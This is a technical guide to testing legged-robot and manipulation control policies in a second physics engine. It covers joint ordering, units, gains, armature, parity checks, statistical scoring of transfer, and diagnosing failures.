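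The joint readings do not reveal this. The test engine returns joint angles of (0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the policy reads the second number as the angle of the left knee, which therefore appears to be exactly where it should be. The mix-ups in the commands and the readings cancel, and only the body's tilt and rotation look wrong. A plot of commanded against measured joint angles can therefore look perfect while four of the six joints receive commands meant for other joints.

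The repair is to reorder the observations before they reach the policy and to undo the reordering on its actions. If P is the matrix that puts the test engine's list into the policy's order, then

$$q_{\text{policy}} = P\,q_{\text{engine}}, \qquad a_{\text{engine}} = P^{-1}\,a_{\text{policy}}.$$

For the toy robot, the policy's six slots take entries 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6 of the engine's list. To convert the policy's output back to the engine's order, the engine's slots take entries 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 of that output, and the 0.8 goes to slot 3, the left knee. If a programmer uses the first list in both directions, the 0.8 goes to the right knee instead. On a robot without ankles, P only swaps two entries and is its own inverse, so this mistake would have no effect until the code was used on a robot with more joints in each leg.

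Each joint's velocity, default angle, gains, action scale and torque limit need the same reordering. Many policies also observe their previous action, which is easy to mishandle. If the program stores the network's raw output, the values are already in the policy's order, and reordering would scramble them. Link order also matters when the policy observes foot contacts or the positions of body parts.

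Isaac Lab has a script that reorders the joints when a policy is transferred between PhysX and Newton. The user writes a file with two lists of joint names, one in each engine's order, and the script computes the mapping. Every name must appear exactly once in each list, so both robot models must use identical names. The developers have tested both directions with the humanoids G1 and H1 and the quadrupeds Go2 and ANYmal-D. The script is written for observations that begin with the robot's base and continue with its joints, so the user has to change the code for any other layout. The developers plan a common robot schema that would give every engine the same joint order.

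### Units, frames and observation history

Engines and simulators commonly describe orientation with a quaternion, four numbers of which one, w, is the scalar part. MuJoCo puts w first. Isaac Gym puts it last, and Isaac Lab moved it from first to last in version 3.0. An upright robot has the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0) with w first. If a program reads the same numbers with w last, the robot appears upside down, turned 180 degrees about its forward axis. A script that copies orientations unchanged between Isaac Lab and MuJoCo therefore works with Isaac Lab 2 but gives wrong orientations with 3.0. Isaac Lab has a tool that searches for quaternions written into code, and an optional warning for those that a program reads while it runs.

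Velocities depend on the frame of reference. A robot that faces along the y-axis and walks forward at 1 m/s has a velocity of (0, 1, 0) in the world's frame and (1, 0, 0) in its own. MuJoCo gives the linear velocity of a free-floating base in the world's frame and its angular velocity in the body's frame, so a program that reads both in the same frame gets one of them wrong.

The point on the body where velocity is measured also matters. In *∇Mimic*, the study of humanoid control, Lu and Chen (2026) mention a reward that compared the reference velocity at each body part's centre of mass with the robot's velocity at the part's origin. With that mismatch, even a perfect imitation would score only 0.991 out of 1. The same sensor name can also refer to different measurements in different software versions. In Isaac Lab 3.0, the sensor called Imu includes gravity in its acceleration, as a real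 accelerometer does. The older sensor of that name is now called Pva and leaves gravity out. For a robot standing still, the two differ by 9.81 m/s².

Many training programs also rescale observations, for example by multiplying joint velocities by 0.05. If the test program leaves this factor out, the network receives joint velocities that are twenty times too high. Some programs instead subtract a running mean and divide by a running standard deviation, and those statistics have to be copied to the test program along with the policy.

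A policy with memory can also fail if the test program orders or initializes the history differently from the training program. The humanoid policies in Lu and Chen's study receive the last ten frames of 93 numbers each: 29 joint positions, 29 joint velocities, 29 previous actions, three numbers for the body's rotation and three for the direction of gravity. A program can store these 930 numbers frame by frame or group the ten values of each quantity together. At the start of an episode, it can fill the history with zeros or with copies of the first frame.

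### From action to torque

Most policies for legged robots don't command torques directly. Each action a shifts a joint's target angle away from a default angle $q_0$, and a controller turns the distance to the target into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_0 + s\,a - q) - K_d\,\dot q, \qquad |\tau| \le \tau_{\max}.$$

Here $s$ is the action scale, $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot q$ is its velocity. $K_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring and $K_d$ like a damper. Every symbol in this formula except $a$, $q$ and $\dot q$ is a setting that someone has to copy to the new engine.

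If the default angles are wrong, a policy that outputs zeros to stand still will make the robot crouch or lean. NVIDIA's *Rigging a Legged Robot for a Locomotion Policy* therefore has users copy the H1's starting angles from the file that defined the training task, then verify them. Stiffness units are easy to mix up because Isaac Sim's interface uses degrees and Isaac Gym uses radians. A stiffness of 20 N·m per radian is 0.35 N·m per degree, so entering 20 in the degree field makes the joint 57 times too stiff.

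Controller gains also affect how well a policy tolerates small errors. *Tune to Learn* (2026) replayed action sequences without feedback and added noise to the actions. The robot still succeeded most of the time with soft gains, but failed completely with stiff, poorly damped ones. A policy that copes well with the gains it had in training may therefore look fragile only because of an error in transferring them.

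Torque and speed limits should come from the real motors. *Booster Lab* (2026) measured how much torque the motors of the Booster T1 humanoid deliver at each speed, and set the limits at the bend in the curve where torque begins to fall off. The limits were 45 N·m and 16.8 radians per second for the joint that swings the leg forward, and 25 N·m and 12.6 radians per second for the joint that moves it sideways. *Booster Lab* also computed each joint's armature and added it to the model before training.

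Armature can be large because the motor turns faster than the joint. With a gear ratio of N, the armature is N² times the rotor's own inertia. A rotor of 0.00005 kg·m² behind a 10:1 gear adds 0.005 kg·m², which may exceed the inertia of a small robot's foot.

Armature determined whether a policy in *SKooP* worked in MuJoCo. The policy controlled the Cyberdog 2, a quadruped, as it walked on its hind legs. It failed with Isaac Gym's armature of zero, but an armature of 0.002 kg·m² was enough to keep the robot upright. The policy then followed linear velocity commands about as well as in Isaac Gym, but with standard friction its squared error in turning speed rose from 0.17 to 0.50.

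The researchers give no reason for the failure at zero, but numerical instability is a plausible one. If an engine computes damping from the velocity at the start of a time step of length h, each step multiplies the velocity of a joint with inertia I by

$$1 - \frac{h K_d}{I}.$$

With h = 5 ms, $K_d$ = 0.5 and I = 0.001, each step multiplies the joint's velocity by −1.5, so the oscillation grows. Adding an armature of 0.005 changes the factor to about 0.6, and the motion dies down. An engine that computes damping from the velocity at the end of the step would be stable in both cases, so settings that work in one engine can be unstable in another.

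Joint damping can mislead in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues warn that high simulated damping can make a policy with jerky commands look smooth. If an engineer copies that damping into the test engine, the motion will look just as smooth there. They also found that policies that consistently violated joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed to transfer to MuJoCo, and they used such violations as feedback for further training.

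### Control rate and physics step

In Lu and Chen's set-up, the policy acts 50 times a second, with four 5 ms physics steps per action. MuJoCo's default step is 2 ms, so an engineer who moves the policy there needs ten steps per action to keep the same rate. With four steps, the policy would act every 8 ms, or 125 times a second, and its ten frames of history would cover 80 ms instead of 200 ms.

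Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim define the rates differently, so the same mistake is easy to make. Isaac Gym can divide each simulation step into substeps, while Isaac Sim always uses one. According to NVIDIA, an Isaac Gym task with a step of 1/60 second, two substeps and one step per action becomes an Isaac Sim task with a step of 1/120 second and two steps per action. Copying the numbers unchanged keeps the policy's rate correct but doubles the physics step.

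### Exporting the interface with the policy

Much of this information exists when training ends, and a program can save it. NVIDIA's *IO Descriptors 101* explains that Isaac Lab writes a file describing a policy's inputs and outputs if the user sets one option. The file includes units and axes for observations that have them. AGILE uses this file for its MuJoCo test. According to Zhao and colleagues, the file lists the joint names, the order of the observations, the history buffers and the action scaling, and AGILE's program uses it to assemble the observations and map the actions automatically. The same code then runs on the robot, with sensor readings in place of the simulated state.

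Sharing code between the MuJoCo test and the robot can also expose mistakes in building the observations before any hardware moves. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for imitating whole-body motion, takes the same approach for the Unitree G1 and the AgiBot X2 Ultra humanoids. But the file describes only the interface. The robot's masses, armature and collision shapes come from the separate MuJoCo model and may differ from those used in training.

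### Collision shapes and self-collision

Developers often simplify collision shapes to save time, and many also switch off contact between a robot's own limbs. Lu and Chen timed 4,096 simulated G1 humanoids in Isaac Lab with PhysX. One policy action took 27.5 ms of computing when each robot had three collision boxes, and 54.1 ms when it had 38 shapes and could collide with itself.

Their experiments also show that the shortcut can hurt a policy's performance. InstantTrack, a program that trains humanoids to imitate recorded motions, originally used a simulation without self-collision. With self-collision switched on, its policies' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means perfect imitation. Different collision geometry accounted for about 0.02, and raising the solver's iterations from 10 to 100 made no measurable difference.

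The likely explanation is that the policies had learned motions in which limbs pass through each other. The recorded motions don't require this. A later version of InstantTrack trained with self-collision reached 0.890, against 0.900 without it.

Changing the engine made much less difference. Lu and Chen's fully trained policies kept their scores when moved between MuJoCo Warp and NablaEngine, an engine the pair wrote for the G1. For policies still early in training, scores in the two engines differed by up to 0.014. Scoring the same policy twice in MuJoCo Warp can give results 0.004 apart. NablaEngine computes the same contact equations as MuJoCo, so these figures don't show that engines matter little in general.

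### Parity checks

A parity check tests whether two engines give the policy the same observations and interpret its commands the same way. Engineers can do a series of these checks before running the policy, starting with the simplest so that each failure has few possible causes. Zhao and colleagues recommend similar checks of the robot model before training, noting that they take minutes and can prevent days of wasted training.

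A static pose is the natural first test. With the physics off, the engineer sets every joint to a different angle, using the same set of angles in both engines, and compares the positions of all links, the total mass and the centre of mass. This exposes a wrong joint order, a reversed axis or a missing part. The pose must be asymmetric, because a robot with both knees bent equally looks the same when left and right are swapped.

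The next test is to drop the robot with its motors off. While the robot is in the air, all its parts fall equally fast, so the joint angles should stay constant. If they change, a motor or a joint spring is still active. The distance fallen will differ slightly between engines if their time steps differ. In 0.3 seconds a body falls 44 cm, and the common semi-implicit Euler scheme overshoots this by 7 mm with a 5 ms step and 3 mm with a 2 ms step. Once the robot lands, the engines may disagree for the same reasons that make cross-engine validation worthwhile, so only gross faults, such as a foot sinking through the floor, need fixing.

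To check the motors, the engineer holds the robot's body in the air with gravity turned off and commands a small step, such as 0.1 radians, at one joint. The command should pass through the same action scaling as the policy's output. If a different joint moves, the joint order is wrong. If the correct joint moves too far, the action scale is wrong. The engineer can then use the shape of the motion to check the gains and armature. With $K_p$ = 20, $K_d$ = 0.5 and a joint inertia of 0.005 kg·m², the joint overshoots its target by about 2%. Adding an armature of 0.005 kg·m² raises the overshoot to 12%. A larger step shows whether both engines limit the torque at the same value.

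The last check covers the observations. The engineer records a few hundred consecutive states in the training engine, together with the observations the policy received, and loads the states into the test engine without advancing time. With sensor noise off, both programs should produce the same list of numbers, up to rounding. Any difference shows which entry is faulty. The network should also produce the same actions from both lists. Contact forces are an exception because each engine's solver computes them, so they can legitimately differ.

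A correctly converted robot need not move identically in both engines. Lu and Chen advanced 16,384 states by one policy action each and measured the error in joint velocity against a high-precision run of MuJoCo. The median relative error was about one part in a million for MuJoCo Warp, which is what two programs with the same equations should achieve, and 5.5% for Genesis. The Genesis error could come from a badly converted robot or from a different but reasonable way of computing contact, and this test alone can't distinguish them, so the simpler checks have to come first.

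### How much to match

An engineer who matches every setting may remove the very differences that could reveal a policy "overfit to a single physics engine's specific characteristics", as NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* puts it. Someone who matches too little will fail sound policies. The way out is to ask of each setting what it ought to agree with:

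| Setting | What it should agree with |
|---|---|
| Joint and link order, units, frames, observation scaling and history | the training program |
| Default angles, action scaling, controller gains, control rate | the training program, and later the robot |
| Masses, armature, joint damping, torque and speed limits | measurements of the real robot |
| Collision shapes, self-collision | the real robot's geometry |
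| Contact softness, friction model, solver, integrator, physics step | nothing, as long as the test engine runs stably and accurately |

The self-collision setting shows why the real robot has to be the reference. If Lu and Chen had copied it from InstantTrack, the policies would have kept their 0.87, but the limbs would still have passed through each other. The same applies to armature in SKooP, where an exact copy of the zero setting failed. A real motor always has some rotor inertia, so zero was wrong in both engines, but the error showed only in MuJoCo.

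Contact settings are the hardest to leave alone, because a sliding foot looks like a fault to fix. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* tuned friction by raising one MuJoCo parameter from 1 to 100, and judged the resulting low tracking error to be an artefact rather than a sign of a robust policy.

A sensible safeguard is to fix all settings before the policy runs and to adjust them only in response to parity checks. Nearly all of those checks are done without contact, so they give no reason to tune away contact differences between the engines. If an engineer instead changes settings until the policy succeeds, the test engine has been used for tuning and is no longer held out.

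For AGILE's MuJoCo test, NVIDIA suggests that users can try reducing the controller gains to 30% of their trained values if the robot is unstable. This helps with diagnosis, because if the robot becomes stable at lower gains, the simulation may have too little armature or too long a time step. But at 30% of a $K_p$ of 20, a joint that carries a load of 3 N·m sits 0.5 radians from its target, compared with 0.15 radians in training. A policy that passes at the lower gains has therefore passed with a different controller from the one used in training. Unless the real robot will use the lower gains too, the engineer still needs to find the cause of the instability and repeat the test at the original values.

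## Running the test and scoring the result

Once the parity checks pass, the same policy attempts the same task from the same starting positions in both engines, and one program scores all the episodes. A misleading score usually means something besides the engine changed between the two runs.

### The protocol

For a policy trained in engine A and checked in engine B, the steps are:

1. Write down the success rule, the other measures and the pass threshold before any run.
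2. Freeze one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) together with its observation statistics and interface settings.
3. Draw N starting states and N command sequences once, save them to a file, and load that file in both engines.
4. Run N episodes in A and N in B, with sensor noise and randomization off or set to the same saved values.
5. Score every episode with the same reward function and the same success rule.
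6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a policy trained in B.
7. Enter the four average scores in a transfer matrix, which has a row for each training engine and a column for each test engine. Each policy's transfer drop is its score at home minus its score in the other engine.

Freezing a policy means not training it further between the two runs. *MASkillBlender* (2026), a study of humanoids that work in teams, moved two policies from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. It transferred one unchanged but gave the other, a carrying policy, more training under broader randomization first. The home score for the carrying policy must therefore be the retrained version's score in Isaac Gym.

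*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used the test engine as a stand-in for the real robot. An AI coding agent developed control programs in MuJoCo, then got five trials per task in Isaac Sim and could repair its code after each one. On barcode scanning, the success rate started near zero and averaged 85% after the repairs. Only the near-zero figure measures cross-engine transfer, because the repairs adapted the code to Isaac Sim.

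A shared random seed can't replace the saved starting states, because two simulators may draw different numbers from the same seed. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends logging an identifier for each starting state instead of relying on the episode number. If a state is saved with the robot's feet sunk slightly into a soft floor, an engine with stiffer contacts may push the robot sharply upward when it loads that state. Starting the robot a few millimetres above the floor avoids this.

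Randomization can differ between engines even when the task file is the same. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that sends one list of randomizations to either of two engines. Only one engine can vary joint armature, so the system drops that item for the other and logs the omission. With randomization left on, the two runs would test the policy on different ranges of robots.

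### Both directions

Suppose a policy succeeds in 100 of 100 episodes in A and 80 of 100 in B. It may depend on A's physics, or the task may simply be harder in B. A policy trained in B helps to tell these apart. As a rough model, let the score of a policy trained in engine i and tested in engine j be

$$S_{ij} = q_i + e_j + h \;\;(\text{the last term only if } i = j),$$

where q is the quality of the policy, e is how easy the task is in the test engine, and h is the advantage of playing at home. The two transfer drops are then

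$$D_A = h + (e_A - e_B), \qquad D_B = h + (e_B - e_A).$$

Their average is h, and half their difference is the gap in difficulty. With only one direction, the two can't be separated.

Jia and colleagues' experiment is a good current example of the whole procedure. They used two engines: MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo that runs many robots at once on ordinary processors, and MotrixSim, from Motphys. They trained the Unitree G1 humanoid on four tasks in each engine, took one checkpoint per task from each, and ran every checkpoint for 100 episodes in both engines without retraining. Each policy kept its training engine's reward function in both runs. Each pair of figures in the table lists the training engine's result first.

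| Task | Trained in | Successes in 100 | Return | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | MotrixSim | 100 → 100 | 408.4 → 405.5 | – |
| Walking on flat ground | MuJoCoUni | 100 → 100 | 354.4 → 354.0 | – |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 100 → 100 | 45.3 → 45.2 | 2.17 → 2.19 cm |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 100 → 100 | 45.4 → 45.3 | 1.97 → 2.04 cm |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 100 → 92 | 45.8 → 42.3 | 5.15 → 5.68 cm |
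| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 97 → 91 | 32.6 → 32.0 | 5.19 → 5.32 cm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 100 → 100 | 84.5 → 79.5 | 4.47 → 5.96 cm |
| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 100 → 100 | 80.6 → 77.4 | 4.31 → 6.20 cm |

Success fell only on the shuttle run, by 8 and 6 points. The model above therefore gives a home advantage of 7 points and a difference in difficulty of only 1. Each policy seems to have adapted to the engine it was trained in. The same calculation doesn't work for returns because the two training engines use different reward weights, so a return of 408 can't be compared with one of 354.

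### What the return hides

For the shuttle-run policy trained in MuJoCoUni, failures rose from 3 to 9 while the return fell by only 2%. A robot collects reward until it falls, so if reward comes in evenly, a fall in the last second of a 20-second episode reduces that episode's return by about 5%. Averaging over 100 episodes makes the drop even smaller.

A success rate can also hide tracking errors. Jia and colleagues count an episode as a success if it doesn't terminate early. By that rule all the wall flips succeeded, although the joints strayed 33% further from the reference motion in one direction of transfer and 44% further in the other. An extra centimetre or two of error may matter for a robot that pushes off a wall.

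Many reward functions are also nearly flat when errors are small. For the quadruped Go1, Jia and colleagues reward velocity tracking with

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{0.25^2}\right),$$

where e is the error in metres per second. If the error doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 m/s, the reward falls from 0.986 to 0.944, or about 4%. An engineer who looks only at the return could easily dismiss this as noise.

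The reward often doesn't include foot slip. A simple measure is the total distance a foot slides while carrying weight during an episode. This is worth reporting separately because contact models differ most in how they handle sliding. Peak torque and the time spent at joint limits are just as easy to record.

For hands, it is useful to measure penetration depth as well as success rate. Abuelsamen cites D-Grasp, whose developers noticed that a grasp with the fingers deep inside the object can raise the success rate, because the object gets tangled in the hand and can't fall out. He recommends measuring the depth with code that was never part of the reward, since a policy that optimises a measure may learn to score well on it without having the property it is meant to capture.

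The success rule needs the same scrutiny. *SkillWeaver* (2026) tightened a standard benchmark's rule because the original also counted episodes as successes when the robot put the object on its target but never let go.

### How many episodes

If a policy's success rates in the two engines are $p_A$ and $p_B$, each measured over n separate episodes, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly

$$(p_A - p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

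For the MuJoCoUni shuttle-run policy, which went from 97% to 91%, this gives a drop of 6 ± 6.5 points, so the true drop could be zero or twice what the test showed. Jia and colleagues report rates of 0.97 and 1.00 at home and 0.92 and 0.91 crossed. The 0.97 and 0.92 belong to different policies, so the 5-point gap between them doesn't measure either policy's drop. That gap also has an interval of about ±6.

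The drop from 100 to 92 is less likely to be due to chance. If the MotrixSim policy were equally reliable in both engines, a split as uneven as 0 failures against 8 would occur less than 1% of the time. Averaging the two directions gives a home advantage of about 7 ± 4 points. The shuttle run therefore reveals a difference, at least for these two checkpoints.

When all 100 episodes succeed, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, which is wrong. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, so the perfect walking scores are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%.

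| Episodes per engine | Interval for the drop, if both rates are near 95% | Failure rate still possible after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±14 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±6 points | 3% |
| 500 | ±2.7 points | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.15% |

Robotics experiments often use as few trials as the top row of this table, or fewer. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and reports an uncertainty of ±19 points for a single success rate near 90%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Those trials may take minutes in simulation, so there is little reason to stop a cross-engine test at 20.

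Using the same starting states in both engines can make the test more sensitive. McNemar's test then looks only at the states where the policy succeeds in one engine and fails in the other. If b states go against the test engine and c go the other way, with b the larger, the exact form given in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

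If the runs behind the drop from 97 to 91 were paired, the p-value would depend on which states failed in each engine. If the three states that failed in the home engine also failed in the other, then b = 6, c = 0 and p = 0.03. If all three succeeded there, b = 9, c = 3 and p = 0.15. The success counts are the same in both cases, so a team that publishes only the totals leaves out the information needed to tell them apart. Pairing runs incorrectly can mislead just as badly. In a constructed example in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, matching runs by episode number instead of starting state changes the p-value from 0.109 to 0.00003.

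Repeats of one starting state don't count as separate evidence. If the policy and the engine are both deterministic, every repeat produces the same episode. With some randomness, the repeats still resemble each other, so *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), which ran each seed three times, computed its intervals by resampling whole seeds rather than individual runs. Rerunning and keeping only the best result is worse. *SkillWeaver* does this for its benchmark scores, and in a transfer matrix it would inflate the score of whichever cell had the most reruns.

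These intervals all describe one checkpoint, which is enough to decide whether to put that policy on a robot. Showing that a training method transfers well requires testing several policies trained from different random seeds.

### When the task changes along with the engine

In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained 100 policies with different random seeds for each combination of task, learning algorithm and training engine. They tested each policy 100 times in every available version of the task. One task was the inverted pendulum, in which a cart moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. The table gives average scores on this task for three learning algorithms, out of a maximum of 200.

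| Algorithm | Trained in Bullet: score in Bullet, in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo: score in MuJoCo, in Bullet |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 182, 2.4 | 199, 112 |
| SAC | 153, 2.4 | 199, 130 |
| DDPG | 175, 6.0 | 17, 105 |

They concluded that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from and that policies trained in Bullet don't generalise. The experiment can't really support these conclusions, because they used existing versions of each task, which may differ in motor strength, masses, time step, reward and observation layout. They point out that most of the observation entries were dummy values in Bullet's version of another task, a four-legged walker called Ant.

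The pendulum results also look like a task mismatch. The cart and pole don't need to touch anything, so contact differences between engines have little effect. Yet none of the 100 TD3 policies trained in Bullet scored even 10 in MuJoCo. It is much more likely that commands or observations meant something different in the two versions than that 100 separately trained policies all found exploits that fail so completely.

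DDPG had the strangest result. Its MuJoCo-trained policies scored 17 in MuJoCo and 105 in Bullet, a transfer drop of −88. Errors in the training engine can't explain a higher score in another engine. DDPG mostly failed to learn the task in MuJoCo, although TD3 and SAC learned it there, and its policies still earned more than half the maximum score in Bullet's version. All three algorithms' MuJoCo-trained policies scored between 105 and 130 in Bullet, regardless of how well they did in MuJoCo. Bullet's version seems so forgiving that its score is a poor measure of the policy. When the transfer drop is negative, the engineer should compare the task definitions. A policy that fails in the engine it was trained in isn't worth testing in another.

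The spread between seeds is the more durable finding. Nearly all the TD3 policies trained in MuJoCo reached 200 in that engine, but their scores in Bullet ranged from about 75 to 200. Someone who trained only one policy could have reported either good or poor transfer, depending on the seed.

Newer studies also change other things along with the engine. *PhySA* (2026), a study of smooth humanoid walking, changes the engine and the robot together in some table rows and acknowledges that neither effect can be isolated. Abuelsamen describes a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym and half as often when another group replayed them in MuJoCo, but that group had also lowered the friction. To attribute a drop to the engine, a team has to build both versions from the same robot model and task definition.

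### Leaving out the difficult part

A test can also be too easy. Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, trained a robot arm in PhysX to pick up mugs by the handle. It succeeded there 93% of the time with upright mugs and 94% with inverted ones. The same checkpoint succeeded between 85.2% and 90.0% of the time in Newton, and they suggested that how the policy represents observations and actions transfers across physics engines.

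In the Newton test, the policy moves the gripper to the handle and decides when to close it. The program then checks that both fingers touch the handle before a fixed routine stabilises the grasp and lifts the mug. Simplified collision shapes represent the finger pads and the handle.

This setup leaves out most of what a second engine is useful for testing. Thin curved handles are difficult for collision detection, and holding an object tests friction, creep and penetration. If the policy had learned a grip that held in PhysX only because of a contact error, the simpler shapes and the stabilising stage could hide the problem. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests the approach and first contact, with the lift standardised. Within that scope, the result is useful because it shows that the policy still finds the handle and closes at about the right moment.

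The transfer drop can't be properly calculated either, because the 93% and 94% come from a different procedure. The Newton runs also varied the gripper's starting height by increasing amounts, and the success rates for upright mugs were 89.2%, 85.4% and 90.0%. The largest disturbance gave the best score, so this variation apparently didn't make the task much harder. The hardware trials can't show which simulation was closer to reality, because the results are too imprecise. The real arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with each mug position, and Qiu and colleagues give an interval of 49% to 94% for that result.

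Two more runs would make the experiment much stronger. The first is the staged routine in PhysX, which would give a matching score for the home engine. The second is a Newton run with the original shapes and no stabilising stage, which would test the grip.

### Setting a pass threshold

Requiring positive evidence that a policy is good enough is sounder than passing any policy whose drop isn't statistically significant. Under the significance rule, a policy is more likely to pass when the test is small. For example, a policy that succeeds in 10 of 10 episodes in its home engine and 7 of 10 in the test engine would pass, because so few episodes can't establish the difference.

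A pass rule might require a success rate of at least 95% in the test engine, with 95% confidence, and an increase in tracking error of no more than 25%. Jia and colleagues' walking and dance policies would pass. Both shuttle-run policies would fail on success rate, and both wall-flip policies would fail on tracking error despite their perfect success rates.

Such a rule is fair only with many episodes. With 100 episodes, it allows one failure, so a policy with a true success rate of 97% would pass only about one time in five. With 1,000, it allows 38 failures, and the same policy would pass more than nine times in ten.

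The required success rate should depend on how serious a failure would be, so it should be higher for a humanoid that could fall than for a robot that could drop a mug. It should also be achievable in the test engine, and a policy trained in that engine gives a rough estimate of what is achievable. If that policy succeeds in only 90% of trials, a policy trained in another engine that succeeds in 88% has done well, and a 95% threshold would mostly measure the difficulty of the task.

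Hardware results are the best guide, where a team has them. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, ran matching episodes in simulation and on the real arm. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. The simulated attempt succeeded and the real one failed in 57 pairs, while the reverse happened in 10. With gaps like these, a team that needs 80% success on the robot needs a higher rate in simulation. But a simulator can also underestimate a policy. Abuelsamen cites one that succeeded in 47 of 50 real attempts but only 6 of 50 simulated ones, so almost any threshold would have rejected it.

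A team can check its threshold by running policies whose behaviour on the robot it already knows. If a policy that has worked on the robot for months fails the test, the threshold or the test engine is wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. This helps more when the real and simulated results agree closely. According to Abuelsamen, one such method saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the correlation between the two is high, and none when it is near zero.

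## Finding the cause when a policy fails in the second engine

When a policy walks in its training engine and falls in the test engine, the score doesn't tell the engineer why. Someone may have made a mistake in carrying the policy across. The policy may be fragile, or it may have lost an exploit. The fault may also lie outside the policy, in either engine or its settings. Six tests help to separate these causes, and it makes sense to start with the cheap ones:

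1. Repeat the parity checks, comparing every entry separately.
2. In the test engine, run a control policy, meaning one that already works on the real robot. If it fails too, suspect the test engine or its robot model.
3. Send the same recorded commands to the robot in both engines and find the first time step at which the motions part.
4. Change one setting at a time.
5. Look at contact forces, penetration and energy at the step where the motions part.
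6. Vary friction, mass and similar parameters inside the training engine. If ordinary variation breaks the policy there too, it is fragile.

If the failure is still unexplained after all six, the policy may have been using an exploit.

### Translation mistakes that look like physics

*Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, by Claude Opus (an AI model), Chekuri and colleagues, describes a humanoid policy that worked in Isaac Lab but collapsed in MuJoCo. The team spent weeks adjusting contact softness and motor gains before finding three mistakes, none of them in either engine's physics.

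One mismatch concerned the heading that the policy should follow. The policy receives it as six numbers, the first two columns of a rotation matrix. The training program wrote these row by row, and the MuJoCo program wrote them column by column. For a robot that should face straight ahead, the two orders give (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Both lists have the same magnitude and the same largest entry, so parity checks that compared only such summaries passed for months. On one walking clip, the robot's heading was wrong by up to 179.9 degrees. A one-line correction cut this to 8.8 degrees, and the robot then stayed up for 12.2 seconds instead of 2.2, without retraining the network.

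Another mistake was in a small adapter between the MuJoCo program and the exported network, which had each passed their own tests. The program grouped its inputs by type, but the network required them frame by frame, and the adapter rearranged them incorrectly. As a result, the network's commands were off by several radians. A parity check should therefore cover the whole chain, from the simulated state to the final motor command.

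When and how the robot fails can also be clues. UniLabSim's *Sim-to-Real Troubleshooting*, a guide written for hardware, lists swapped joint order as the first cause to consider when a robot falls immediately. For buzzing joints, it suggests comparing the controller gains with those used in training.

### Running a control policy

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* checked its hand-built MuJoCo model of the quadruped ANYmal D by running the robot's released walking policy in it. The policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes, and its speed error was 0.069 m/s, compared with 0.072 m/s in the original recordings. When other policies later fell in all 80 episodes, the MuJoCo model was therefore unlikely to be the cause.

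A control policy has to make similar demands on the physics to the new policy. One that walks slowly on flat ground hardly tests the contacts that a jumping policy needs. It should also run through the same interface code as the new policy, because otherwise it won't reveal a mistake in that code. A very robust control policy may still work despite an error in the test engine that would make a good but less robust policy fail.

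A team building its first robot of a particular type has no control policy for it. A simple hand-written controller that makes the robot stand, squat or lift a known weight can partly substitute for one, although it exercises far fewer motions.

### Replaying recorded commands

In an open-loop replay, the engineer records the motor commands from one episode and sends them to the robot in both engines. The policy no longer reacts to what happens, so any difference in motion comes from the engines, the robot models or the starting state.

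When the same target angles are replayed in both engines, the moment the motions diverge helps identify the cause. If they diverge while the robot is still in the air, contact can't be the cause, and the settings to check are gains, armature, torque limits and time steps. Replaying torques instead of target angles narrows this down. If the motions agree under equal torques but not under equal targets, the motor controllers differ. If the motions diverge when a foot lands, contact is worth checking, though some difference there is normal because the engines model contact differently.

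A replay should start at the beginning of the episode. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, and that restored runs drift from the original by millimetres to centimetres. In MuJoCo, they also had to restore the solver's initial guess, which affects the forces it computes.

Some tools replay states instead of commands. They place the robot in each recorded pose, so the replay can reveal a misplaced link but not a difference in motors or contact forces. RoboVerse, which runs the same robot tasks in several simulators, uses state replay for locomotion because aligning the controllers is impractical (*Unaligned Control*).

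Replays that move one joint at a time can also miss a fault. *Sim-to-Real gap in RL* (Albardaner, San Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared the seven-joint arm of the TIAGo robot in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and reality. The two simulators responded alike when each joint received a sudden new target separately, but differently when several joints moved at once.

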